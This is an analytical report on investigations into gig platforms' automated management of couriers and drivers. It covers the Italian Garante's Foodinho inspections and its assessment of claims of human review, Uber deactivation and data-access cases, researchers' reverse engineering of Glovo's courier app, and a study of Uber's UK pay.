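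### Time, skill and what a single visit misses

Both Foodinho cases took about 23 months from the first visit to the decision, although the second involved three times as many days on site. Most of the time therefore went to analysis, correspondence and the formal procedure. In the first case, the Garante took 16 months to send its charges. A platform can change a lot before a decision is issued. Deliveroo, for example, had stopped using its ranking by the end of 2020, almost seven months before the Garante's decision of 22 July 2021.

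The work also needs someone who can read a database query and notice what it leaves out, and someone else who knows which labour laws apply to couriers. In 2019 the company supplied several key documents in English and translated them only later. In the second case the Garante complained again about untranslated documents, and about explanations that were needlessly long and sometimes inconsistent.

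Even skilled inspectors can observe only the systems running on the day they visit. In December 2022, Foodinho was not using facial recognition. It restarted tests in early February 2023 with 3.28% of active couriers. The share had risen to 15.55% by the day before the second visit and reached 32.61% two weeks after it. By September, the check was back in use across the country. Inspectors who had visited only in December would have found the system switched off and might have treated it as discontinued.

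A visit can also prompt a company to make changes. Foodinho published a new privacy notice on 23 December 2022, nine days after the inspectors' first visit ended. The inspectors had already taken a copy of the old notice, so the Garante could still assess it.

The route maps show how a correct observation can mislead. In July 2019 inspectors looked at past deliveries and took them to confirm that Foodinho kept the full route for about ten months, after which only the pick-up and delivery points remained. In December 2022 they looked again and found full routes more than four years old, going back to October 2018, about ten months before the first inspection. The cutoff they saw in 2019 may have been the date Foodinho's full-route records began, rather than the result of deleting routes after ten months.

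Foodinho may have started saving full routes only in October 2018, so there were no older ones for the inspectors to see. Or it may have deleted routes after ten months and stopped doing so around the time of the first inspection. The second explanation fits better with what the company later told the Garante, that its original ten-month limit had proved too short. But the screen would have looked the same in July 2019 either way. To tell which explanation was right, the inspectors would have had to see the deletion rule itself, or come back a few months later and check whether the oldest routes had gone.

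## Testing the claim that people made the decisions

Foodinho answered the charge of automated decision-making by arguing that its staff closed the accounts and could also change scores and add places to a slot. The company had a lot to gain from this argument, because it would not have to offer the safeguards in Article 22 if people were meaningfully involved.

A platform may not have to explain a decision if a person helped make it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticised this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. A month later Italy similarly narrowed its own law, so that the duty to inform workers covers only "fully" automated systems.

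Under the 2018 guidelines, a meaningful check requires a reviewer who has authority and competence and considers all the relevant data. Each condition needs its own evidence. Overturned decisions show authority, training and instructions bear on competence, and a log of what the reviewer opened can show which data they considered. The name on a login is not evidence of any of the three. The employee who disabled Sebastian Galassi's account, for instance, was carrying out a manager's instruction.

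Under the guidelines, companies should also record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage. Foodinho had no assessment covering scores or account closures when the inspectors came, and the one it wrote in February 2024 left out closures and blocks. It therefore had to assemble its evidence of human involvement after the investigation had begun.

The stage at which people are involved matters because almost any system involves them somewhere. Trade unions sued Foodinho in Palermo, and in 2023 the court held that the company had alleged human involvement without proving it. The court added that even if Foodinho had proved it, people would have entered data or started the system, and the software would still have made the final decision.

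### When a score counts as the decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), human involvement came at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

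The case led to the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling that calculating a score can itself be a decision. The Court relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could refuse to explain a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

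An auditor can look for the same kind of evidence by counting how often human reviewers depart from the score. If they almost never depart from it, the score probably determines the decision. But the count is not conclusive, since careful reviewers would also rarely depart from a score that was nearly always right.

The Garante cited the ruling in its case against Foodinho, although the facts are not quite parallel. The software itself used couriers' excellence scores to set the booking order, with no second company involved. The ruling is more useful for account closures. Foodinho said that when it acted without a customer's complaint, it found the accounts through periodic database queries. If staff simply closed every account the queries listed, then listing an account was in effect the decision to close it.

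### The expert report and its query

Foodinho submitted its expert report on 27 December 2022, two weeks after the inspectors' first visit. The report dealt mainly with what the company called the grievance process, which leads to deactivation. If a courier answers the first warning within the six days allowed, the operations team considers the reply and either reactivates the account or sends a termination letter. If not, the termination letter goes out. So someone considers the courier's side only if the courier replies.

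The expert concluded that deactivating an account required manual action, and that staff had few enough deactivations to have handled them all. The figures came from a query of the company's database, which the Garante obtained in February 2023. One of its conditions was

`o.email ilike '%.%operator%'`

In SQL, a database query language, `ilike` ignores capitalization when comparing text and each `%` matches any run of characters, so the condition keeps a record only if the operator's e-mail address contains a dot and, somewhere after it, the word "operator". With that filter, the expert would have found an operator behind every deactivation it returned, whether staff had made all deactivations or one in ten.

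The name of the query file ends in "manual_deactivations", which fairly describes what the query collected. The query could have counted manual deactivations, but it could not have shown that all deactivations were manual.

The filter may also have removed deactivations made by Foodinho's own employees, if any of them had addresses without the word "operator". The number of missing records is therefore not a count of automatic closures. A better query would have grouped every deactivation by the account that made it, with a separate group for records that named nobody. Even that would show only whose login was used, because a script can run under an employee's login.

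### What the daily totals can show

The Garante next compared the expert's total with the one an employee had retrieved in front of the inspectors. The table converts both into daily rates. Its last column shows how long one person could spend on each case if they handled all of a day's cases in eight hours.

| What the total includes | Period in 2022 | Total | Per day | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
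| Deactivations in the expert report | 1 March to 20 December (295 days) | 3,768 | 12.8 | 38 |
| Deactivations found by inspectors | Whole year | 6,369 | 17.4 | 28 |
| Deactivations and blocks | Whole year | 60,230 | 165 | 3 |

The inspectors' daily rate for deactivations is 37% higher than the expert's. If the expert's count was complete, the remaining 2,601 deactivations must have happened in the other 70 days of 2022, at about 37 a day. Foodinho could have cleared out old accounts in January, for example, but it seems more likely that the expert's query missed some records because of its filter. A monthly breakdown of the 6,369 deactivations would have been strong evidence either way.

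The Garante added the 53,861 blocks to see the staff's full workload. The resulting figure of 165 cases a day overstates that workload, because the system imposed blocks automatically and staff became involved only when they checked whether to reactivate an account. The decision gives no figure for how often they did this.

Foodinho told inspectors that it automated the blocks, which made up 89% of all blocks and deactivations that year. In most cases where a courier lost access to an account, there was therefore no need to infer automation from workload figures.

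Foodinho replied that the final result could still be "equal or even greater" with a higher average, and that this confirmed the value of human intervention. It seems to have meant that its staff could have handled the extra cases too. That may well be true, but the expert had used a low number of deactivations as evidence that people made them, and the company was now drawing the same conclusion from a higher number.

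The higher number doesn't prove the opposite, though. A single employee would have had almost half an hour for each deactivation, and Foodinho had a team. The Garante concluded only that the expert's premise of a light workload was unverified, and these figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

A high enough workload figure can rule out meaningful review. If ten people working eight hours had to close 10,000 accounts in a day, they would have 29 seconds for each one, too little to consider all the relevant data about a courier. A lower figure shows only that review was possible, since an employee who has 28 minutes for a case may spend ten seconds on it.

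A total also cannot establish what happened to one courier, and Article 22 is about individual decisions. The same employee may read one file carefully and approve the next with little scrutiny. To check a single closure, an auditor would need to know when the employee opened the case, which records they looked at, what they wrote and how soon they confirmed the closure. Knowing how often that employee had rejected similar alerts would also help.

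### Averages and manual changes

The expert made a similar argument about new couriers, whose documents Foodinho had to check before they could start. The average validation rate was low enough for a person to have checked the documents, but the Garante found peaks in the detailed data well above the rate that the expert considered humanly possible.

An average can hide this. Suppose the records show 10 checks an hour for nine hours and 210 in the tenth. The average is 30 an hour, or two minutes per document, which sounds reasonable. But 70% of the documents were checked in the tenth hour, at a rate of one every 17 seconds.

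Peaks do not prove automation either, because several employees may have been working at once, or one may have saved a batch of finished checks together. The rate for each employee and the time between checks would be more informative. The published decision gives neither the size of the peaks nor the expert's threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how far apart they were. The peaks also concern only the checks on new couriers, so they do not show that software closed anyone's account.

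For the excellence score, the expert ran a query to count manual changes and found 198 across Italy over seven days, or about 28 a day. Foodinho called this "significant" supervision and stressed that staff sometimes increased the number of places in a slot.

The Garante objected that the expert had examined changes to scores and slots, not how couriers got their scores. The system scored each of Foodinho's thousands of couriers, so if somebody later corrected a few scores, the software had still assigned the rest. An employee who raises the number of places in a slot from 50 to 60 decides how many couriers can work, but the scores still determine who can book first.

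Couriers who disagreed with their customer ratings could ask for a correction, but they did not know which customer or order a rating came from, so they could only make what Foodinho called a "general" objection. The company did not explain how it handled these objections or what they could lead to. The other three parameters had no comparable procedure. A count of objections and of the scores changed as a result would have been much better evidence of human oversight than the 198 changes.

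### Who closed the accounts, and why

Foodinho also gave the Garante a list of grounds on which it deactivated accounts without a customer's complaint. Some were almost mechanical, such as using two accounts in one's own name in different cities at the same time, or using booking bots, which the company detected by their speed. The Garante concluded that such grounds left no real room for a person to check anything, and that Foodinho claimed to carry out a "manual verification" but had not shown that it affected the outcome.

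This reasoning is stronger for some grounds than for others. Someone reviewing a suspected bot could still ask whether the time stamps were reliable or whether the courier had an explanation. The Garante also included the ground "other", which covered cases that fitted no category and relied on non-standard data. Those cases would presumably need human judgement most, but Foodinho had not described what its staff did in them, and this counted against it. Accordingly, the Garante held only that blocks and at least some deactivations were solely automated, not that software had closed all 6,369 accounts.

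In December 2022 Foodinho said that it used outside call centres only to bring in new couriers and to help couriers in real time. But the data behind the expert report included numerous deactivations by staff of two call-centre companies, Comdata and Trizma, and Foodinho produced no evidence that it had given them instructions for this work. The Garante treated this as a breach of the rules on processors. It also matters for the quality of human review, because people without instructions on when to close an account are poorly placed to judge whether a particular closure is right.

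The same file conflicted with Foodinho's statements about why it deactivated accounts. The company had said that it never did so because couriers declined work. In March 2023 it added that "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" appeared in its systems only because the whole group used one platform, and that staff in Italy did not use either reason for blocks or deactivations. But the file included both reasons, and in some entries the operator who closed the account had entered "REASSIGNMENTS" as the reason.

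According to Foodinho's website, an order is reassigned when a courier refuses it or cancels it after accepting it. The Garante therefore concluded that couriers could lose their accounts for turning down work, a penalty that Italian law forbids. It did not say how many couriers had lost their accounts for this reason.

At least some of these entries could have a more innocent explanation. Foodinho's list of grounds included couriers picking up an order and then reassigning it to keep the contents. An operator dealing with such a theft might have chosen the general label for reassignments. The notes on a few of the cases would probably have shown whether this had happened. Theft would not explain "Bad rating", and Foodinho did not offer this explanation in its published replies. The records do support the company's claim that people carried out these particular closures, but they list reasons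 that the company said those people did not use.

Foodinho's lists of grounds were also incomplete and inconsistent with each other. They left out the automatic removals from a slot, which inspectors learned of only in July 2023. The company replied that these couriers lost only the slot and kept their accounts. That is different from losing an account, but the courier still loses the income from that slot.

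### Uber's two reviewers

Uber tried to prove that people were involved by describing its procedure. Four drivers had gone to court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the first ruling, Uber's EMEA Operational Risk team used software to detect possible fraud. The law firm De Clercq reports that, by Uber's account, the team then investigated each alert using internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before they could deactivate an account.

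The district court accepted this explanation in March 2021 and found meaningful human intervention. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. It concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023, a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer).

The drivers received a notice accusing them of fraud, and WageIndicator reports that Uber had no personal contact with them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the company called the decisions final and ruled out reactivation. A reviewer who does not hear from the driver probably sees little beyond what the software flagged, and so can hardly consider all the relevant data.

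Requiring two people to agree does not solve this problem. Suppose each reviewer would spot half of all false alerts. Together they will miss a quarter of them if they work independently, but half if the second follows the first. A court can learn from the rule how many people had to approve a closure, but not whether they worked independently or what either of them looked at.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about essentially the same procedure, so much depends on who has to prove what. The Dutch law professor Zwenne (2024) asked whether the deactivation judgment reversed the burden of proof. In Dutch civil cases, the party making a claim normally has to prove it, but the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply. The Garante relied on this GDPR requirement when it faulted Foodinho for not showing that its manual checks were significant.

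Putting the burden of proof on companies can be hard on those that review cases carefully but keep poor records. Putting it on workers would be worse for them, because they would have to prove that nobody had properly considered their case when the company has the logs and the reviewers. Workers can still lose when the company bears the burden. Metikoš notes that the Court of Appeal refused one driver's request for information while granting most of the others.

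When the drivers later sought penalties because Uber had not complied with the judgment, the company still said that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automatic deactivations, in a case that began with complaints by 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its notice, *Automated decisions*, reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The finding does not mention permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber had told the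 Amsterdam courts required two employees to agree.

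## What analysis of the couriers' app revealed

The inspectors' third visit to Foodinho, in July 2023, followed a report about Glovo's courier app. Researchers outside the company had been testing the app since 2021, first as Tracking Exposed and from 2023 as Reversing.Works. They claimed that the app sent couriers' location to outside companies when the couriers were off shift, and that Glovo kept a "hidden" score on each courier, separate from the excellence score that couriers could see. The Garante confirmed that the app tracked couriers off shift and that outside companies received their data. The hidden score was 4.5 for every courier in Italy.

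### From a closed account to a test device

The researchers' original question was about a rider who lost a Glovo account the day after taking part in a strike. The company blamed a technical error on its servers. When the rider's lawyer made an access request, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration data. Priori (2024) describes this in *Reverse engineering per le masse*, the slides of a talk by one of the researchers. In *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*, the Digital Freedom Fund, which later gave the group a grant for the case, traces the project back to 2019, when several couriers in Turin lost access to their accounts after a protest.

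App analysis could not explain why the rider had lost the account. A banned account produces no traffic to study, and the researchers could not recreate its conditions with another account. So they investigated what data the app collected and where it sent that data. A volunteer agreed to share a working account.

Priori ran the app on a clean Android device and left it alone for 48 hours. Nobody worked a shift on the account during the test, so any data the app collected was from off-shift time.

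The researchers began by reading the app's code. Its list of permissions included the camera, the phone's storage and precise location, even when the app was in the background. The code also contained several software development kits (SDKs), packages of code from other companies that may send data to those companies. But code shows only what an app can do. Exodus Privacy's *Focus on Deliveroo Rider app*, an earlier study of a 2019 version of Deliveroo's app, warns that reading code can miss trackers and cannot predict how the trackers it finds will behave.

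To find out when the app read the phone's position, Priori used Frida, a tool that inserts new code into a running program. An Android app gets the phone's coordinates by calling two functions, one for latitude and one for longitude. Priori replaced both with versions that logged the time of each call. The log shows that the app read a position in Bologna at 1:58 a.m. on 28 July 2021.

The log proves that the app read the position, but not that the app sent it anywhere. To check that, the researchers had to read the app's encrypted network traffic, so they routed it through mitmproxy, a program that poses as the server the app connects to. If the app accepts the connection, the program can decrypt each message, record it and pass it on. In July 2021 the researchers recorded version 2.95.0 of the app sending latitude, longitude and altitude to Braze, a company that handles messages to app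 users.

Impersonating the server did not always work. In September 2022 the proxy could not connect to mParticle, a company that combines data about app users, although the researchers knew that the app contained its SDK. A second recording of the traffic, made without decrypting it, showed that the app was breaking off the connection. The SDK was checking the server's certificate and had rejected the proxy's, a defence known as certificate pinning. Priori used Frida to switch off the check, and a message to mParticle then appeared with the courier's coordinates in it. With the proxy alone, the researchers would have recorded no data going to mParticle and could have concluded that the app sent it none.

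### What the outside companies received

The Garante received the report about the app on 7 July 2023, and the inspectors arrived 19 days later. They used the backend to check which SDKs the app contained and what data it sent to the SDKs' makers. The table compares their results with the researchers' claims. Those claims come from Priori and from AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, an article based on the group's main report. The inspectors' results and the company's explanations come from the Garante's 2024 decision.

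| Recipient | What the researchers reported | What the inspectors found | Purpose Foodinho gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braze | Location, phone number, e-mail address, ID | E-mail address, phone number, courier ID | Service messages and advertising, such as bonus offers |
| mParticle | Location, phone number, e-mail address, ID | Courier ID | Sending the right message to the right courier, and analysis |
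| Firebase (Google) | Usage data linked to name and e-mail address | Device and operating system details, courier ID | Detecting crashes |

The inspectors' list includes no coordinates. One likely reason is that an SDK can send data from the phone directly to the SDK's maker, bypassing Glovo's backend. The coordinates in the researchers' recordings travelled this way, to servers belonging to Braze and mParticle. Foodinho's staff also told the inspectors that the SDKs could send more data than the app explicitly sent. A recording made on the phone was therefore better evidence of whether coordinates were sent than a check of the backend.

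However, a recording cannot show the legal relationship between sender and recipient. AlgorithmWatch called the recipients unauthorised third parties. Foodinho replied that they were processors working under contract, so it had only made data available to its own suppliers. It admitted "technical errors" and said it had stopped them as soon as it knew. The Garante nevertheless found that sending the data breached the rules on data minimisation, legal basis, informing couriers and data protection by design.

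According to AlgorithmWatch, Glovo's privacy policy did not mention Braze or mParticle at the time of the researchers' report. Glovo's current privacy notice for couriers in Italy names both.

### Tracking with the app closed

Foodinho's staff first told inspectors that in Italy the app located couriers only while they were registered for a slot. Later in the same visit, they said that Google Maps, which was built into the app, collected the courier's position on its own schedule, even when the courier was off shift. They said the company's systems received this information but the company did not use it. They also said that a 2021 bug in the command that started the tracking might have caused it to run continuously.

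The bug could explain the recordings of July 2021, but not the similar results the researchers got when they repeated the test in September 2022 and July 2023. The Garante found that GPS ran when the app was in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the courier had not opened it. A privacy notice told couriers that the company would receive their location only during the hours when they were making deliveries.

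The researchers' log could not have shown whether Google Maps was responsible, because the script that Priori published recorded each request for the courier's position but not which component of the app made it. Frida can also record the chain of function calls behind a request, which would have separated Glovo's own code from Google's. This would have helped to test the company's explanation, although the app collected the courier's position either way.

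### A rating of 4.5

The claim about a hidden score came from a message that the researchers recorded in July 2021, in which the app sent the volunteer's account details to Glovo's server. These included the volunteer's name, phone number and city, and a field called "rating" with the value 4.5. The researchers could not match this rating to any score that Glovo had told couriers about. They called it hidden because it was "clearly present in the infrastructure" but absent from the app's screens and the documentation.

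That description was accurate. AlgorithmWatch also reported that the score was active and rated the courier's performance, which the recording could not show. It had asked Glovo about the score, but the company declined to comment.

The weakness was that the researchers sampled only one account. If real ratings were spread evenly over ten possible values, two couriers would have the same rating by chance one time in ten, and five would all match one time in 10,000. Recording 4.5 from all of five accounts would therefore have strongly suggested a fixed value. Real ratings tend to cluster near the top, so the researchers might have needed more than five accounts, but a second account with a different rating would have been enough to rule out a fixed value.

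One account was much better evidence for the claim about location. Couriers use the same app, so if it sends one courier's coordinates to Braze, it probably sends other couriers' too. The main weakness in this inference is that a company can switch functions on for only some users.

Foodinho told the inspectors that the 4.5 was a leftover fixed value, separate from the customer-feedback rating in its database. It said it did not use that rating in Italy, but earlier in the same visit it had said that the excellence score used it.

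The researchers had therefore found a number that measured nothing, while a real rating was stored in a database they could not access. The company said the system still calculated that rating for couriers working in Italy. Foodinho later defended "rating" as a meaningless mathematical value that was the same for everyone, which is true of the 4.5 but not of the figures in the database.

The main evidence that the database rating had no effect in Italy is the company's own statement. The company had earlier said that the excellence score used the rating, which suggests the opposite, though its staff may have confused two figures that both came from customer feedback. Inspectors could have checked by changing a test account's database rating and seeing whether its excellence score changed when recalculated.

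The Garante held that the fixed value was unlawful even if nobody used it, because it was inaccurate and unnecessary data. Foodinho had attached to each named courier a rating unrelated to that courier's work. The company told the Garante that it had removed the value on 10 January 2024. The researchers' report led to the removal, although they had misjudged what the value was.

### From the phone to the server

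An app's traffic shows what data leave the phone, but not what happens to them afterwards. The recorded traffic would look the same whether a courier's position sent at 2 a.m. ended up in an advertising profile or a crash report, or the server deleted it on arrival. When the security company mnemonic (2020) tested other mobile apps in 2019, it collected large amounts of traffic but found it hard to interpret without inside knowledge of the companies' systems.

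Reversing.Works deals with this limit by turning to regulators. Its researchers work with couriers to look for surveillance or illegal data transfers in an app, and if they find evidence, they press a data protection authority to examine the company's servers, according to an April 2026 post about a talk on the group's methods (chpietsch, 2026). *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems*, the group's report for the European Trade Union Institute, likewise recommends that unions, reverse engineers and regulators work together (Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2023).

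This depends on the regulator's willingness to act and on the age of the evidence. In 2022 the researchers sent the Garante an informal warning, which it rejected because the data were too old, according to the Digital Freedom Fund. Glovo releases a new version of the app about once a week, so it can always reply that it has since fixed a problem. In 2023 the researchers ran the test again and sent a technical report that the Garante could check quickly. Repeating the test also made it harder to dismiss the original finding as an accident.

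The first inspections in the case took place seven months before the report arrived, because of the message to Sebastian Galassi's account, and most of what the Garante found about scores and account closures came from the company's own records. The Digital Freedom Fund nevertheless presents the €5 million fine as the result of a complaint based on this research. EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, a statement seeking partners for Reversing.Works in other countries, makes a narrower claim that fits the Garante's decision better. It credits the group with a crucial role in uncovering the tracking outside working hours and the sharing of data with undisclosed companies.

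### Breaking the terms of service

Platforms' terms of service usually forbid reverse engineering. When announcing the group's report, Claudio Agosti, who led the research with Priori, admitted to breaking Glovo's terms. He argued in *Glovo + Sindacati + Reverse Engineering + GDPR = ecco il report* that terms of service are not law and that breaking them was the only way to produce the evidence sent to the Garante.

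This argument may reassure a researcher, but it offers less protection to the courier who lends an account. Under its terms, Glovo could close an account for any reason, and the courier would then lose the income from it. Researchers cannot easily use invented accounts instead, because platforms check workers' identity documents. The safest course for the courier would be to lend an account that is still active but that they no longer depend on for work.

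Researchers also face suspicion of being hackers or industrial spies, which is one reason the Digital Freedom Fund wanted to support a successful case. EDRi calls for legal protection for people who use these techniques to hold companies to account, and says the research is expensive. The fund granted €44,500 for the Glovo case and has since given Reversing.Works another €28,355 for work on food delivery platforms in Germany. That project, described in the fund's *Data protection violations against platform workers in the food delivery sector*, is still under way and is meant to combine technical investigations with complaints from couriers to regional data protection authorities.

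Trade unions are starting to adopt the approach. Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* summarises a manual that advises unions to use technical methods to recover workers' data even without the employer's cooperation. In December 2023 the researchers gave a talk, *Mobile reverse engineering to empower the gig economy workers and labor unions*, on how activists could repeat their tests.

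### Other workers' apps

Deliveroo, like Glovo, sent couriers' data to Braze. Exodus Privacy had found four trackers in the 2019 version of Deliveroo's rider app, and when it recorded the app's traffic, some of the data went to Appboy, as Braze was then called.

*Gig Work at What Cost*, a much larger study by Pradeep, Gunawan and colleagues, covers 16 platforms in the United States, including Uber and Lyft. The researchers signed up as workers under their real identities, attempted the background checks, and obtained accounts that were ready for work on seven platforms. For jobs that involved travelling, they built portable equipment to record an app's traffic on the move. Their method could therefore capture what an app sends during a job, which the Glovo researchers' 48-hour test of an idle account could not.

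They found that 15 of the 16 platforms shared workers' personal data with unrelated companies, 60 in all, including social media and advertising firms. All 15 shared the phone's advertising ID, 14 shared workers' full names and 12 shared their email addresses.

In two cases the data included a hash of the worker's US Social Security number. A hash is a code calculated from the original number and designed to be impractical to reverse. But a Social Security number has only nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in under two minutes and find the match.

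Pradeep and colleagues reported this to Uber, Lyft, TikTok and Meta. The gig platforms said the collection had been unintentional and changed their website settings. The researchers' later checks were consistent with a fix.

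## Rebuilding decisions from workers' own data

Uber calculates pay on its servers, so recording the app's traffic does not show the method. Drivers can learn more by using access requests to obtain the company's records of their trips and payments. But a driver whose hourly pay has dropped can't tell from their own file whether everyone's pay dropped or only theirs. With files from a few hundred drivers, an analyst can compare people who worked in the same months and see which changes they had in common.

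Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation, arranges data requests for gig workers in the UK and Europe. Its founder, James Farrar, won the UK Supreme Court case that gave Uber drivers workers' rights. In 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, workers who registered with the group would receive their data before deciding whether to add it to a shared pool. Drivers later signed an affidavit that allowed the group to make requests and receive replies on their behalf.

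### What comes back

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of Uber's pay in the UK, describes what Uber sends drivers who request their data. A typical reply had 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems, about 35 of them CSV files (tables stored as plain text). The researchers used Uber's guidance document to work out what the columns meant, then checked their reading against drivers' weekly earnings reports and with drivers themselves.

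Uber did not include a trip number linking the tables, so the researchers had to infer from time stamps which payment belonged to which trip. This worked for ordinary trip payments but not for passenger discounts or charges such as London's congestion fee, which Uber reimburses.

Since early 2023, Uber has not shown UK drivers what the passenger paid for a trip, and it forbids them to ask. But its replies to access requests included the fare for most periods, so the researchers could calculate how much of it Uber kept.

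Other companies may send far less, as Glovo did to the rider who lost an account after a strike.

### The Amsterdam access cases

A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, took Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam to get their own data and an explanation of how the companies' software used it. The table combines WageIndicator's summaries of the rulings with what van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about the first ones.

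| Information sought | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: matching drivers with passengers | Refused | Granted |
| Uber: pricing of trips in advance | Refused | Granted |
| Uber: ratings | Data behind the ratings, without passengers' identities | Granted, including how Uber calculates the average |
| Ola: fraud probability score | Personal data used for the score | Granted |
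| Ola: earning profile | Personal data used for the profile | Granted |
| Ola: allocation of journeys | Refused | Granted |

The district court considered a request for all personal data too general and let Uber ask the drivers to be more specific. It also denied them access to their internal profiles, the tags Uber had attached to them, and reports based on passengers' feedback. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the court held the drivers had not shown that matching had a legal or similarly significant effect.

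That reasoning meant the drivers had to show what the matching system did to them before they could learn how it worked. Worker Info Exchange and the union criticised this burden of proof, and objected that Uber could blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers. Blurring would also hamper analysts, who need locations to compare pay for similar trips.

The Court of Appeal required much more disclosure. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their respective weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They did not have to hand over a formula or code, but they could not refuse everything by citing trade secrets. Such a disclosure might resemble the list of weights Foodinho gave for Florence, which an outsider can test against real scores.

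The court also ruled that a PDF does not count as structured and machine-readable, so the companies had to provide data in a commonly used electronic form. Uber had a month to comply and faced a penalty if it did not.

Eurofound records an October 2023 ruling that Uber had failed to comply. The ruling concerned explanations for closed accounts. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable", according to *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023).

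It is less clear whether the companies ever explained how they matched drivers with rides and set pay. The Oxford researchers wrote in 2025 that Uber's pricing still depended on undisclosed factors, which suggests that the judgment did little for transparency in the long term. But Uber had changed its UK pricing since the judgment, so it may have explained the old system and not the new one. Ola's compliance is also unclear.

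### The €10 million fine

Instead of suing, 21 French Uber drivers complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in June 2020 through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Another 151 drivers joined later. CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, which fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 and announced the fine in January 2024.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) describes how drivers reached the access request form in their app. A driver opened the menu, tapped "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry", then logged in to reach the form. Uber argued that an average driver could manage this even if it took six clicks. The authority objected to the many steps combined with unhelpful labels, since few people would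 look for their data under "Legal concerns". Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by adding a privacy centre to the app.

Drivers who found the form could still have trouble reading the reply. Uber sent the data as CSV files, which use commas to separate columns. In France and the Netherlands the comma also marks decimals, so a spreadsheet program may not recognise it as a column separator, in which case the driver sees lines of text instead of a table. Uber did not explain how to fix this. It said CSV was a suitable format because people could analyse the data further. That is true for researchers with 258 drivers' files, but a driver who only wants to look up a payment would probably prefer a PDF.

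The guidance notes explaining the columns were 26 pages long and available only in English. Uber argued that French drivers could read them because their licensing exam tests basic English. The authority pointed out that candidates need only four correct answers out of 20 in the English part, and that the level tested is enough for menus and timetables. Uber published translations in June 2022.

The other faults were in the privacy statement. Uber wrote that it kept data as long as necessary for various purposes, and generally for at least seven years after someone asked it to delete their account. The company said listing every retention period would add tens or even hundreds of pages. The authority accepted that Uber could give criteria instead, but found its criteria too vague for drivers to work out how long Uber would keep their data. Uber also did not name the countries outside the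 European Economic Area where it sent data, or properly explain which safeguards applied. Until November 2022, the statement did not explicitly mention the right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service.

The authority rated these breaches as low in seriousness. It fined Uber €5 million for its handling of access requests and €5 million for the privacy statement, each 0.42% of the legal maximum of €1.19 billion. Uber said it had fixed a small number of "low impact" issues and that the regulator had dismissed most of the drivers' claims (The Star, *Dutch watchdog fines Uber 10 million euros over privacy regulations infringement*, 2024). Uber lodged an objection (DutchNews, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights*, 2024). Three earlier Dutch fines against Uber were still unresolved in August 2026 (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million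 euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

The fine helped research that pools workers' data by removing obstacles to requesting and reading that data. It did less to make the data complete, because the authority's findings about Uber's replies concerned only their format and language. Uber could still omit the trip number from a CSV file that it explains clearly in French.

### Uber's pay across 1.5 million trips

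Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years. They used data on more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, which Uber provided between October 2023 and December 2024 in response to requests by 258 UK drivers. A workshop with 15 drivers helped them choose what to measure. They removed names and e-mail addresses from the data and replaced driver IDs with codes.

They wanted to know what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which it announced in London in February 2023 and had extended across the UK by that summer. Before then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its share varies.

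The researchers calculated hourly pay using two definitions of working time. The first, from a UK employment tribunal, counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, including waiting for a trip. The second, Uber's own, counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. Neither pay figure deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
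|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting time, one year each side, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting time, same years, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Uber's average cut of the fare | 25% | 25% | None |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
| Fare income Uber kept after paying the driver, per hour on trips (January 2020 to February 2022, March 2023 to October 2024) | £8.47 | £11.70 | +38% |

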